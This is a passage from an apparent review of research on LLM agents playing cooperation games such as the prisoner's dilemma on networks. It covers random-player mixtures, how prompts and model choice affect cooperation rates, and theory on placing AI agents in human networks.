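The original experiment suggested that some pupils played without a stable strategy, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced 20% of the agents with players who chose at random. On the fixed networks, the simulated curves then followed the rises and falls of the human curves more closely, and the correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.69 on the lattice and from 0.62 to 0.74 on the network with hubs. Under reshuffling, the random players improved some measures and worsened others. The response after cooperating improved on the fixed lattice, but the slope after defecting still had the wrong sign.

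The researchers also tried every share of random players from 10% to 90% on the lattice. The distribution of cooperation rates matched the pupils best when half the players were random, and the average error in the cooperation curve was smallest at 60%. The fit for the response after cooperating kept improving up to 90%.

Most of these improvements are arithmetic effects of adding random players. Random players cooperate half the time, which raises an average that was too low, and mixing them with agents who cooperate 29% of the time widens the spread. People on the lattice who had just cooperated did so again about half the time, as random players do. This match does not show that half the pupils played at random. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues present the 20% mixture as an illustration, not as a way of making the model humanlike.

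### How much depends on the prompt and the model

The wording of a prompt can affect cooperation more than any feature of the network. Fardnia and colleagues used four small open models and had eight agents play 16 rounds of a donation game with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, letting them add and remove links. Agents cooperated 65% of the time with a neutral prompt, 93% when asked to maximise society's wealth, and 89% when asked to maximise their own, although a defector earns more in any single round. Being able to choose partners did give agents a selfish reason to cooperate, but such a large change from a few words makes it hard to treat any single prompt as neutral.

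The choice of model had an even larger effect. When all eight agents used the same model, Mistral cooperated in every round on all three starting networks, while Gemma 3 cooperated 19% of the time on one network and 76% on another. Some of Gemma 3's difference between networks may be due to chance, since each game had eight agents.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues told agents that their neighbours were human and report that this substantially affected the results. Han and colleagues instead asked each agent to act as a human. Neither team ran the other's prompt on its own network, so we cannot tell how much of the difference between their results comes from the models and how much from the wording.

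Detailed personalities can make agents more varied. Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, gave agents running on a small Llama model one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, which classify people partly by whether they decide by thinking or by feeling. In pairs, "feeling" agents cooperated 76% of the time and "thinking" agents 22%. Among 50 agents on fixed networks, cooperation was highest on a regular network with four neighbours each and fell as Qiu randomly rewired more links. The agents chose a separate action for each neighbour, so this was not the multiplayer game. The variety also came from Qiu's prompts, so the simulation is not evidence of how varied people are.

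Another approach is to give the agents a rule for responding to neighbours. In *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*, de Curtò and de Zarzà simulated 40 agents on fixed networks. They compared agents that relied on a language model alone with agents that also copied successful neighbours and learned from their own earnings. Cooperation among the agents using only the language model levelled off at 55%, and they did not react when the researchers forced 15% of the agents to defect. The agents with the added rules reached 80% cooperation and recovered within eight rounds. Because the researchers had built in the rules that produced this recovery, it shows that the agents became more adaptable, not that they became more like humans.

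*CoopEval* (2026) reports that current models nearly always defected in four social dilemmas when nothing in the game supported cooperation. Repeating the game is one such support, so the result does not predict how these models would play on a fixed network. It does suggest that newer models may not cooperate as readily as GPT-4 and the small open models did.

### People and language models on one network

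Three 2026 papers describe designs for mixed groups of people and AI agents, though none of them used a prisoner's dilemma. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) compares networks of people, networks of agents running on Grok 4 Fast, and networks that are half people and half agents. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), groups of 24 people and agents described abstract pictures to a new partner in each of 40 rounds, and tried to make their descriptions similar. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) recommends comparing people, agents and mixed groups while keeping everything else about the network the same.

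For the prisoner's dilemma there is a theory of mixed networks. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, added computer-run players to the model behind the b/c > k rule. Ordinary players copy successful neighbours, while the computer-run players sit at random places and never change their behaviour. Some of them reward neighbours who cooperate and give nothing to neighbours who defect. When b/c is below k, cooperation is favoured if the share of these players exceeds

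((c/b)k − 1) / (k − 1)

With b/c = 3 and four neighbours, as in the Plön experiment, the threshold is one player in nine. "Neutral" players, who neither give nor take, also help because they separate cooperators from defectors, but their threshold is one in three. Too many computer-run players of either kind keep cooperators from forming clusters. In simulations with four neighbours and a b/c of 3.5, cooperation peaked when computer-run players made up 40% to 50% of the network.

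Like the rule it extends, the theory assumes that people copy their best-paid neighbour, which they rarely did. The rewarding players also treat each neighbour separately, which participants in the multiplayer game cannot do. Unless an experiment gave both kinds of player the same options, researchers could not tell whether cooperation rose because of the agents or because some players could respond to individual defectors. Fu and colleagues ran further simulations in which language models controlled the planted players, and again found a threshold and a best share, but the ordinary players were still simulated. They describe experiments with people and AI agents on the same network as future work.
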